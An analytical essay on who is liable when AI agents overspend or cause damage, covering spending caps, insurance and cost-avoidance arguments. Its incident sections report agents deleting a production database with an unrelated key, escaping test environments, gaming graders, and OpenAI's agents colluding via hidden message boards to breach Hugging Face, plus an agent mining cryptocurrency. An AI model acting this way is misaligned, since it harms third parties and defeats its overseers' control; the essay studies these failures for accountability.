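On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that the FTC was expected to demand information within weeks. The inquiry reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of test environments.

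The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and people can hardly avoid harm from an agent they don't know about. But Ferguson has argued for a strict reading of that test. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he didn't think a developer should be liable for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the settlement order the following year. The same reasoning could protect a developer whose customer left an agent running without a limit, but not a developer that ran the harmful agent itself.

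Ferguson's insistence that "audit trails tell the real story" may affect operators sooner. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. Such logs could also help an injured third party, if she can obtain them in a lawsuit. Otherwise the inquiry offers her little, because its purpose is to enforce the law against companies rather than to settle individual claims.

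### Whether the liable party can pay

The DN42 operator asked strangers for donations towards a $6,531 bill. Anyone with a claim against that operator would have had to identify the person behind a username and then collect from someone who apparently had little money. Lior suggests that the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. These companies have more money than the operator, but that doesn't show that they were at fault.

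An operator with little money also has less incentive to take care. Suppose the contractor could lose only $2,000 before going bankrupt. Without a cap, he faces a 2% chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of $40. With a cap that limits the damage to $1,000, his expected loss is $20. The cap saves him $20 but costs him $120, so he will probably skip it if he considers only what he might owe, even though it would save the print company an expected $160.

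Insurance could compensate strangers harmed by an agent, but ordinary business liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they tend to leave out the same financial losses that tort law does. Some insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Operators who assume their existing policies cover their agents may not learn otherwise until there is a claim.

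The Agentic Risk Standard of April 2026 is meant to build something like insurance into each job. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A neutral account holds the fee until someone checks the result. An *underwriter*, a business that takes on risk for a price, charges the user a 20-cent premium. The agent's provider must deposit $1 as collateral before it receives the $10. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, the user gets the fee back, the provider can lose its deposit, and the underwriter makes up the rest of the loss. If the provider refuses to deposit collateral, a human has to cancel the job or accept the whole risk.

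The underwriter sets its premium by a formula:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, c is the share of the money that collateral covers, M is the amount at risk, and λ is an extra charge for costs and profit. For a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure and collateral covering half the amount, the premium would be $75 with no extra charge and $120 with an extra charge of 60%.

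Hua and colleagues tested the standard only in a computer simulation of 5,000 jobs. The average chance of failure was 15%, a figure they chose for the model and did not try to match to real agents. Simulated users compared the premium with their own rough estimate of the risk and decided whether to buy cover. In the runs where the underwriter knew the true risk of every job, the results were:

| Extra charge (λ) | Users who bought cover | Fall in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
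|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 61% | −1,412 |
| 1.0 (premium doubled) | 13% | 24% | Positive |

The 61% is less impressive than it looks, because the underwriter was insolvent by the end of that run. The model treats covered users as fully repaid even when the underwriter has no money left, and it doesn't count their premiums as losses. Users appeared safest, with losses down by as much as 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risks and charged too little for cover. In the most extreme case, the underwriter finished 67,483 in debt.

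The simulation does show that the rules work together and that a modest extra charge could keep the underwriter solvent, at least when it judged risks perfectly. With a 10% extra charge, the underwriter finished 3,419 ahead. Whether a real underwriter could stay solvent this way depends on how often real agents fail, and Hua and colleagues describe estimating risk as the bottleneck. Some of them work for t54.ai and Virtuals, which have a commercial interest in agent payments, so independent tests with real losses would be especially useful.

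Even a successful version of the standard would pay only the user who hired the agent, so it wouldn't cover the print company's $9,000 loss. Compulsory car insurance is a closer model for strangers, because it is meant to pay people the driver injures. Insurers would find that cover harder to price for agents, since a stuck agent could take down any website it can reach, while a currency exchange can lose only the money the user hands over.

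## The argument that whoever holds the resources has control

Insurance and damages deal with a loss after it happens. Preventing the loss may be easier, because an agent stops when nobody pays for its next step. On this view, whoever pays for an agent can control it and should therefore answer for what it spends.

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent needs paid compute for every step it takes.
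2. The accounts and hardware that supply this compute belong to people or organisations.
3. These resource holders can limit or withdraw the supply cheaply.
4. Whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should answer for it.

Defenders of this argument conclude that whoever holds the resources both has control and is accountable. The first three premises support only the claim about control. The fourth is about who should bear losses, so someone could accept that the bookseller could have stopped her agent and still deny that she should pay.

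The fourth premise comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent such losses.

Suppose a job like the DN42 scan has a 1% chance of running up an unwanted $6,500 bill, an expected loss of $65. The operator could prevent it by restricting the agent's key, for $5 of her time. The cloud company could prevent it by phoning to ask whether she really wants five large machines, for $20. Under the Hand formula, each would have to take its precaution if the other did nothing. Calabresi's test assigns responsibility to the operator, whose precaution is cheaper because she already knows what the job is for. Leaving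 it to the cloud company would waste $15 a job.

### Versions of the argument

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes part of this case in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, though he was writing about the summer's hacking incidents rather than spending. He argues that a language model produces plausible text, and that a plausible plan may not be acceptable. A junior engineer who had to break into a test server would understand that stealing the answers misses the point, but a model might propose it. Newport compares giving such a system powerful tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged some cars, he says, nobody would say it had gone rogue. He calls running a hacking agent for days without monitoring it "spectacularly negligent".

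That seems right about monitoring. Newport also thinks AI companies should prefer other designs, such as self-driving software or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But each of those systems does one kind of job, and neither could have ported Bun. Many operators would lose a lot of useful work if they gave up agents altogether as a precaution.

A second version concerns crypto wallets, which hold the secret keys needed to send cryptocurrency. Some companies say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses several ideas. The paper uses the term intelligence autonomy for an agent that chooses its own steps, and execution autonomy for software that resists tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, because it only automates payment by letting the agent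 pay without asking anyone. Ordinary payment systems can do that too. The operator can still shut down the servers, though this may be harder if the agent pays for its own.

In *Much Ado About Autonomy*, the newsletter writer robotwave similarly argues that an agent works with credentials in a human's name, and that what people call its autonomy is mostly a long stretch when nobody is watching. In 1999, NASA software called Remote Agent controlled a distant spacecraft and restarted a piece of equipment that seemed to have failed, without help from the ground. People on Earth had still set its goals and remained accountable for the mission. NASA had good reason to give it this independence, since radio signals take a long time to cross space. On Earth, robotwave notes, an agent can contact a human in milliseconds. The human may take longer to reply, especially at night.

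The version about compute is older and concerns governments more than operators. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip that way. They listed four useful properties:

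- Compute is *detectable*, because the largest AI systems fill big data centres and use tens of megawatts of power.
- It is *excludable*, because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.
- It is *quantifiable*, because people can count chips and measure their performance.
- It has a *concentrated supply*, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

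Excludability and quantifiability apply well to an agent's spending, since a cloud company can cut off an account and meters what it sells. The other two matter much less, because five rented machines hardly stand out in a data centre and the number of chip factories doesn't affect the bookseller's bill. Sastry and colleagues were mainly concerned with the most advanced models. They expected compute governance to work less well for small deployments and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. So their work supports using compute to control AI, but the bookseller can't expect a regulator to watch her account.

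### What a holder can limit

With a *hard cap*, the provider refuses requests or pauses services once spending reaches a set amount. There is usually some delay, so the most a customer can owe is roughly:

largest bill = cap + spending rate × delay

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes in enforcing spending caps on its Gemini API, the service through which other programs use its models. Customers pay for any usage during that delay. Under a $100 cap with the same delay, an agent spending at DN42's average rate of $272 an hour would run up a bill of about $145. The accounting agent's rate of $50,000 an hour would result in a bill of more than $8,400.

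A prepaid balance should limit the loss to the money in the account, but only if the provider promptly notices when it runs out. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *How to set organization usage limits?* warned that an account could stay below zero for hours before it shut off. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), another user described an agent that ran up a debt of more than 110 times the prepaid amount. This is one customer's report, so it doesn't show how often prepaid balances fail to limit losses.

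*Narrow credentials* limit what an agent can do, and *expiring credentials* limit how long it can do it. An agent that only reads a catalogue doesn't need a key that can rent servers. Once a key expires, nobody can use it to start more machines, though machines already started with it may still be running. InfoQ recommends a separate cloud account for each agent workload, short-lived keys, and access only to the models that the application uses.

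A *ban on large machines* limits the rate of spending, but it works best with a limit on how many machines the agent can start. Ten machines at two cents an hour can cost at most $33.60 a week, but the ban would also allow a thousand of them, which would cost $3,360 a week. *Alerts when machines start* limit spending only if somebody acts on them.

For purchases, the useful limits are on the payment itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved sellers, and mandatory human approval above a set amount. The wallet itself should enforce these limits so that they still hold if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

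### The caps that providers enforce

Hard spending caps became much more common in 2026. Google introduced caps for its Gemini API on 16 March, seven months after a billing fault left some developers with bills of over $70,000 for services they had not used (PPC Land, *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, 2026). In July it added caps for selected cloud services (Mitchell, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*, 2026). OpenAI had offered hard caps before, but users complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that the company had turned their cap into an alert without telling them. OpenAI brought hard caps back on 22 July, according to the software company Torii.

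Amazon's position is less clear. AWS has published instructions for a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project, but in late August it was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers. On 4 December, Convective's *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* still said that AWS did not offer a hard limit on an account. These can both be true, because a project limit does not cap a whole account and many customers may not have the new feature. On 1 December, AWS also announced spending limits for its model service, Bedrock (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*).

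| Cap | What it covers | What can still cost money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model use by a project or a whole organisation | A small amount of use before the limit takes effect |
| Google's Gemini API | Model use by one project | About ten minutes of further use |
| Google Cloud | One of four eligible services in one project | Requests already under way, and machines and storage that stay on |
| AWS spend limit | One project, for customers who have the feature | Tax, which the limit leaves out |

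Operators have to turn these caps on and read how each setting works. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which lets requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes them fail, so an operator who sets only an alert has no cap.

The Google Cloud cap would have done little for the DN42 operator. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, two for AI models and two for running code on demand. The cap doesn't pause ordinary rented machines, which probably made up most of the DN42 bill. The AWS limit would have been more useful because it stops everything in a project. But the operator would have had to set it early, because AWS won't accept a limit below its estimate of likely spending, which includes the cost of machines already running. Someone who discovered thirty servers would have to stop some of them before setting a low limit.

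Google Cloud's monthly cap also resets automatically on the first of the month, which restores the service. If a stuck agent reached a $100 cap on 31 January and kept retrying, it could spend another $100 on 1 February. A cap on a single run would prevent this. Torii observes that AWS can set one on a Bedrock run, while Google caps monthly spending.

### Holders who cannot tell what is happening

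A cloud company such as AWS measures usage precisely but may not know whether that usage is worthwhile. Thirty busy servers could be handling a successful product launch or running a pointless scan. To find out, the company might have to inspect its customers' work, which many of them would dislike. Sastry and colleagues raise the same privacy problem for governments that want to know what is running in a data centre.

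The account owner knows what the job is for but may see little of the agent's work. Each provider can cap only its own charges, as Torii points out. An agent with $100 caps at three companies can spend $300 without any of them knowing the total.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever has the best real-time view of an agent can price the risk accurately and act to reduce it. When a company sells an agent as a finished service, the seller probably has that view. The customer pays the bill, but the seller can see when the agent has retried the same step 4,000 times. Calabresi's test would then often make the seller liable instead of the customer.

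Defenders can reply that a holder doesn't need to understand an agent to limit it. A $40 cap limits spending equally well whether the job is useful or useless. Newport's dog owner doesn't have to predict which car the dog will hit. This is a good answer where a suitable cap exists, though somebody still has to know that the cap should be $40 rather than $400.

### Holders who gave no instructions

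The account holder may not be the person directing the agent, as with the bookseller and her contractor. At the three-person agency that InfoQ described, thieves gave the instructions.

The agency had planned to use Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected a bill of less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that customers used to enable models, so every model was available by default. The agency could have used temporary credentials, which have been available for over a decade, and AWS could have left expensive models off until a customer asked for them. It is hard to say which precaution would have been less burdensome, because a safer default would have protected thousands of customers but also inconvenienced many who wanted those models.

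In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) separates three layers of control. The developer decides how the agent behaves by default, the company that deploys it supplies credentials and limits, and the user makes the request. In his example, a user asks only for a draft reply to a complaint, but the agent emails a customer's private information to someone else. The deploying company had connected the agent to its email, and the developer had let it send messages without confirmation. Looking only at who holds the account would miss the developer's role.

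### Reasons to leave an agent running

A spending cap that is free to set can still be expensive if it stops the agent. *The Sky's the Limit* (theburningmonk, 2023) notes that a business with a spending limit on AWS becomes unavailable when it reaches the limit, and that the right limit is hard to find. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers. The owner thinks there is a 1% chance each month of a $5,000 runaway bill, an expected loss of $50. A cap tight enough to prevent that bill has a 5% chance of cutting the agent off on a busy day and losing $2,000 in profit, an expected loss of $100. She would be better off with a looser cap or none.

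The companies that sell caps acknowledge this problem. AWS says its spend limits are designed for experiments, learning and test projects, and suit a live service only if a short pause is acceptable. Some of its optional early controls can also destroy work. If a custom AI model on reserved capacity is one of the main costs, AWS may delete the model to stop the charges, and the customer then has to train it again.

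Providers also earn money from usage. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said before its December conference, "We think about agents as the customers," according to Faisal. A company that sells to agents has an interest in making it easy for them to buy. But at the conference Garman also announced the Bedrock limits and Greenlight, a service in preview that holds agents to rules they can't change. Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, reports that AWS also announced a way to route work among models, since not every task needs the most advanced one. AWS waived most of the DN42 bill, so runaway agents can cost it money too.

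The web hosting company Vercel went further by pausing production deployments by default when customers reach a spending amount they have set. Vercel's *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default* attributes the change to customer feedback, so commercial pressure doesn't always favour leaving things running.

Even where it does, the defenders have a strong reply. The shop owner leaves her agent uncapped because she expects to earn more that way. If she keeps the extra profit, she should also bear the occasional loss, especially when it would otherwise fall on a stranger.

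### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry). Brinsa explains that the agent was working in a staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it had a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a suitable key in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

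No spending cap would have prevented this, because a cap limits only what the operator owes the provider. One command costs almost nothing, and deleting a database would, if anything, reduce the hosting bill. An alert for new machines would not have gone off either, because the agent started none. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes more generally that the same model can cause very different losses for different customers, depending on the task and the assets involved.

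A narrower credential would have worked. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but the key let it break them, and Brinsa concludes that access usually matters more than instructions. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, he wrote that "we had no idea" it could also delete data. He added that Railway had given no warning.

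Railway largely agrees. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company already offered keys limited to a single project. But he accepts that its process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work required. Railway's website also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the method the agent used carried out deletions immediately. Within days, Railway added the same 48-hour window to that method.

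TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS started rebuilding its data by hand, but Railway later recovered the database. It also reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers.

Defenders of the control-point argument can accept all this and count credentials as resources, along with money and compute, since someone issued the key and someone could have restricted it. This answers the objection that budgets don't prevent damage. But it makes the third premise harder to defend, because a company usually has a few budgets but may have hundreds of keys in old files, and checking them all takes a lot of work.

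### Which holder should answer

Under the argument that the resource holder should answer for the loss, either company could be accountable, because PocketOS held the account and Railway held the hardware. Calabresi's test is needed to choose between them.

By this test, Railway is the better party to hold liable for the missing 48-hour delay. Suppose adding the delay took $20,000 of engineers' time and protected 100,000 customers, or 20 cents per customer. If every customer instead spent half an hour checking keys, at $50 an hour, the total cost would be $2.5 million, so Railway could prevent this kind of loss far more cheaply. For an ordinary overspend, the account owner is usually the better choice, because only she knows how much the job is worth.

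Under a better version of the argument, each party would therefore answer for the limits it could most easily set. The account owner would answer for the budget and any keys whose powers she knew or should have known. The host would answer for unsafe defaults and irreversible deletions, and the contractor for his instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's similar view that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control over an autonomous system.

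This version of the argument gives some reason to question Google's rule that customers pay for overspending. Only Google can shorten the ten-minute delay before a cap takes effect, and it would have more reason to do so if it paid for the extra use. However, a customer who knew that Google would pay could set a $1 cap and run an enormous job for ten minutes. Google could perhaps pay for genuine accidents and refuse obvious abuse, but telling them apart would also cost money.

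The victim may also be the cheapest cost avoider. The print company could perhaps have spent $40 on a tool that limits how many pages each visitor can request, while the contractor's cap would have cost $120. Applied to that one website, Calabresi's test would leave the print company with its loss. But if the agent might have overwhelmed any of ten websites, protecting them all would have cost $400, which makes the contractor the cheapest avoider again. Strict liability would make him pay either way, but the case for it rests on fairness, which a comparison of costs can't settle.

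*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the defenders another reply, close to Ferguson's, that treating software as independent helps companies limit their liability. But that doesn't show that PocketOS could have controlled its agent by restricting a key it believed could only change web addresses.

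## The argument that an agent's conduct can outrun its operator's intent

PocketOS could offer three excuses for the loss of its database. It did not want the agent to delete anything. It did not expect a deletion, because it thought the key could only change web addresses. And it had about nine seconds to react once the agent sent the command. People who argue that an agent's conduct can outrun its operator's intent often treat these excuses as one, but each can be true without the others, and they affect blame differently.

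### Unwanted, unforeseeable and unstoppable

The operator usually did not want the loss, but that rarely helps them much. It rules out malice, and it can defeat a criminal charge that depends on knowledge or intent, such as hacking. It does not defeat a negligence claim, because people can be negligent without wanting the harm they cause, as when a careless driver hits a cyclist.

An operator who could not have foreseen the loss has a much better excuse. But as with the supposed responsibility gap, this depends on whether the operator could have foreseen the general kind of loss, and it is fairly easy to predict that an agent with a powerful access key will sooner or later destroy something.

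Whether an operator could have stopped a loss depends on which moment we consider. PocketOS could do nothing in nine seconds, but earlier it could have kept the agent away from old keys or not started it at all. Being unable to stop the loss therefore excuses an operator only if she had no reason to expect trouble while she still had a choice, which makes foreseeability the most important of the three.

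| Claim | What it can excuse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not want it | Deliberate wrongdoing | Carelessness |
| The operator could not have foreseen it | Carelessness about that kind of harm | The duty to explain, debts under a contract, and strict liability |
| The operator could not have stopped it once it began | Failing to step in | The decision to start the run, and how she set it up |

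### Why long runs drift

An agent's conduct can differ from its operator's intent partly because the goal it was given is incomplete. An instruction to "catalogue these books" leaves out most of what the bookseller cares about, so the agent has to fill the gaps. An agent can also disregard an explicit instruction when it conflicts with another one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that the company told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had a rule that results be posted on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rule, and spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated test environment to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already used the results.

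Sub-tasks can take an agent further from what its operator intended. To catalogue a rare book, an agent may need to identify the edition, so it looks for a database. The database requires a subscription, which is cheaper with a student account, so the agent claims to be a student. Each step serves the one before it, but the bookseller would never have approved the false claim. The Codex user whose interface check reportedly grew into 826 sub-tasks described the same process on a larger scale. OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence would not, so controls that examine actions individually can miss the problem.

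Long runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a one in 1,000 chance of departing from what the operator wants. The chance of at least one departure in n steps is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

That probability is about 10% for 100 steps, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The formula treats the steps as independent, which they aren't. An early departure stays in the agent's history and later steps build on it, although an agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so the risk per step may also rise as a run continues. Training them specifically to retain instructions helped.

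Impossible tasks are particularly dangerous because the agent has no legitimate way to finish them. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. In May 2026, the company accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files it couldn't reach. A person would probably have asked for the files. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agent instead worked on the problem for a long time and then tried unsuccessfully to break through the restriction.

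Training can make this worse. Developers often train agents by rewarding good results, and a grader that checks only the result will also reward cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that when OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software, the agent copied the original through a security flaw and received a reward for it. A manager who pays commission on every sale without asking how it was made creates a similar incentive.

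Operators and developers control different causes of an agent's conduct. The bookseller writes the goal and decides how long the agent may run, so she should answer for a vague goal and an unlimited run. She can't influence or inspect the rewards used in training. If her agent lies to get a discount because training rewarded such behavior, the developer is more accountable than she is.

### How often agents pursue a bad goal

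Computer scientists at the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft and Nvidia tested one part of this problem. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) define *blind goal-directedness* as a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. They wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, 30 each of three kinds, and gave them to nine models. Another AI model then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent set out to take the undesirable action and whether it completed that action.

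| Kind of task | Example | Agents set out to do it | Agents carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | Send a child a picture that turns out to be violent | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | Run "the script" in a folder that contains two | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Turn off the firewall to improve security | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Agents carried out fewer of the contradictory tasks, partly because nearly half of those tasks were impossible. In the ambiguous tasks, agents sometimes invented missing details, including how much money to transfer, which can lead to misspending.

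The rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4 set out to take the undesirable action in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5%. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, did so in 88.8% but succeeded in only 17.7%. Shayegani and colleagues attribute its low success rate to lack of skill, not caution.

In *Blind Ambition*, the university's own article about the study, Danelski (2026) writes that agents showed these tendencies "80% of the time". That is misleading, because the researchers had refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fail at ordinary errands. The runs also lasted at most 15 steps, so the study can't measure drift over days, and all nine models are now at least a year old. The judging seems sound, since it agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time in a sample of 48 runs, though all 48 came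 from a single model.

Blame depends partly on whether the agent departed from the operator's words or only from the purpose behind them. Someone who tells an agent to improve security by turning off the firewall can fairly complain that a sensible assistant would have questioned him, but not that the agent went beyond its instructions. A user whose agent invents a transfer amount has a better complaint, although he left the amount out.

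The researchers also tested two additions to the instructions: a general warning, and a direction to pause and reflect before each step. With the second, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. Adding a few sentences takes almost no effort, so under the Hand formula an operator should probably include them. They don't replace a limit, though, because some agents wrote that an action was unsafe and then took it anyway. One noted that a 20,000-gigabyte file area would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk, and went ahead because the user had asked for it.

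The lead author, Erfan Shayegani, told Danelski that "the concern is not that these systems are malicious." An operator can foresee trouble without suspecting an agent of malice, just as Newport's dog owner can without thinking the dog is malicious.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents going far beyond what their operator wanted. It is also unusually simple because OpenAI had trained the models, launched the runs and supplied the computing power, so there was no customer or contractor to blame.

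OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In its first full statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left out safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some agents could also use far more tokens than any customer could buy.

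Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* puts the number of agents in the tens of thousands. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but one that got stuck left a request for help in an internal service that others could also reach, and they answered. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found in records covering 7 to 13 July. More than 50 agents posted on this improvised message board within a few hours of the first message, and about 1,200 in all used it. When the first agent's budget was running out, it passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised much of what followed.

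About 700 agents eventually joined the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. Most joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass those answers off as honest. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached an answer. The intrusion therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

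All three kinds of misspending occurred here. The agents wasted computing power on a problem that did not exist. They used budgets meant for separate tests to work on a joint project, which went beyond what OpenAI intended. They also used resources that belonged to third parties, including 41 of Hugging Face's servers and four people's accounts on other services.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was wrong. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and, in its words, "peers doing it". Others refused to take part. Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. So a vague goal can't be the main explanation. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was largely a failure of compliance, and a clearer task description might not have prevented it.

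Forlini points out that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report. It would have helped to know exactly what the company asked the agents to do. An operator who says an agent's conduct went beyond her intent should normally show what she told it.

### What staff had noticed

The first unauthorised notes appeared in mid-May. OpenAI's reports give this sequence for what its staff noticed and did:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
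|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who dealt with the July outage still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
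| 19 July | Another alert showed suspicious activity | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet and built a new message board. The main intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

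The delay left a danger in place and may also have made it worse. The model behind most of the attack was in training while agents could use the earlier board, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. If somebody had traced the problem in May, the model might have had less opportunity to learn to communicate without authorisation.

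### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the attack so that others could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He also asked them to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that he did not ask for cash or a court order.

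The first request was for accountability, and OpenAI partly met it. It published its own report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent records, though Delangue had wanted the whole research community to have them. The investigators took no payment. But their agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so most of what is known about who noticed what comes from the company.

The $100 million in Delangue's second request would have paid for defences against the next attack. The request looks like compensation, but he did not tie the amount to Hugging Face's losses. Because he asked instead of suing, he did not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless or had intended anything, but OpenAI could refuse.

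### Alibaba's mining agent

An earlier case involved less harm to outsiders but a clearer misuse of computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about how the Chinese company Alibaba built the AI model ROME, describes an agent that, during training, diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency (doing calculations that earn digital coins). Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks did not require it.

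The team first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. They initially treated it as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a bad setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times. The team compared those times with the training records and found that they matched periods when the agent was running code. They also found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself.

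The paper describes the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error, which doesn't explain why an agent would mine coins that did nothing for its task. An operator might still honestly misread the first warning as a break-in, because thieves often use other people's servers to mine cryptocurrency. After the logs had ruled out a break-in, further mining would no longer have been a surprise.

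Alibaba itself paid the extra cost of the processors. The paper also mentions legal exposure. The team responded by creating training material meant to keep later agents within their limits.

### The reply that these were failures of supervision

One could say that none of this shows agents escaping human control, because the agents ran on their operators' own hardware and the operators weren't watching closely enough. The advocacy group that sued OpenAI in September took this view, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

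OpenAI's findings support the reply. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it was not using them in these tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Every step the agents took needed a model running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have ended the attack by stopping the runs.

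These estimates may be somewhat generous. When OpenAI made them, it knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring in response to the incident. A monitor that finds a known attack in old records might not have detected it at the time. Still, a day is a long time to respond to an alert, and in June staff had already noticed enough to stop a run without better technology. So the claim that OpenAI could not have stopped its agents in July seems wrong.

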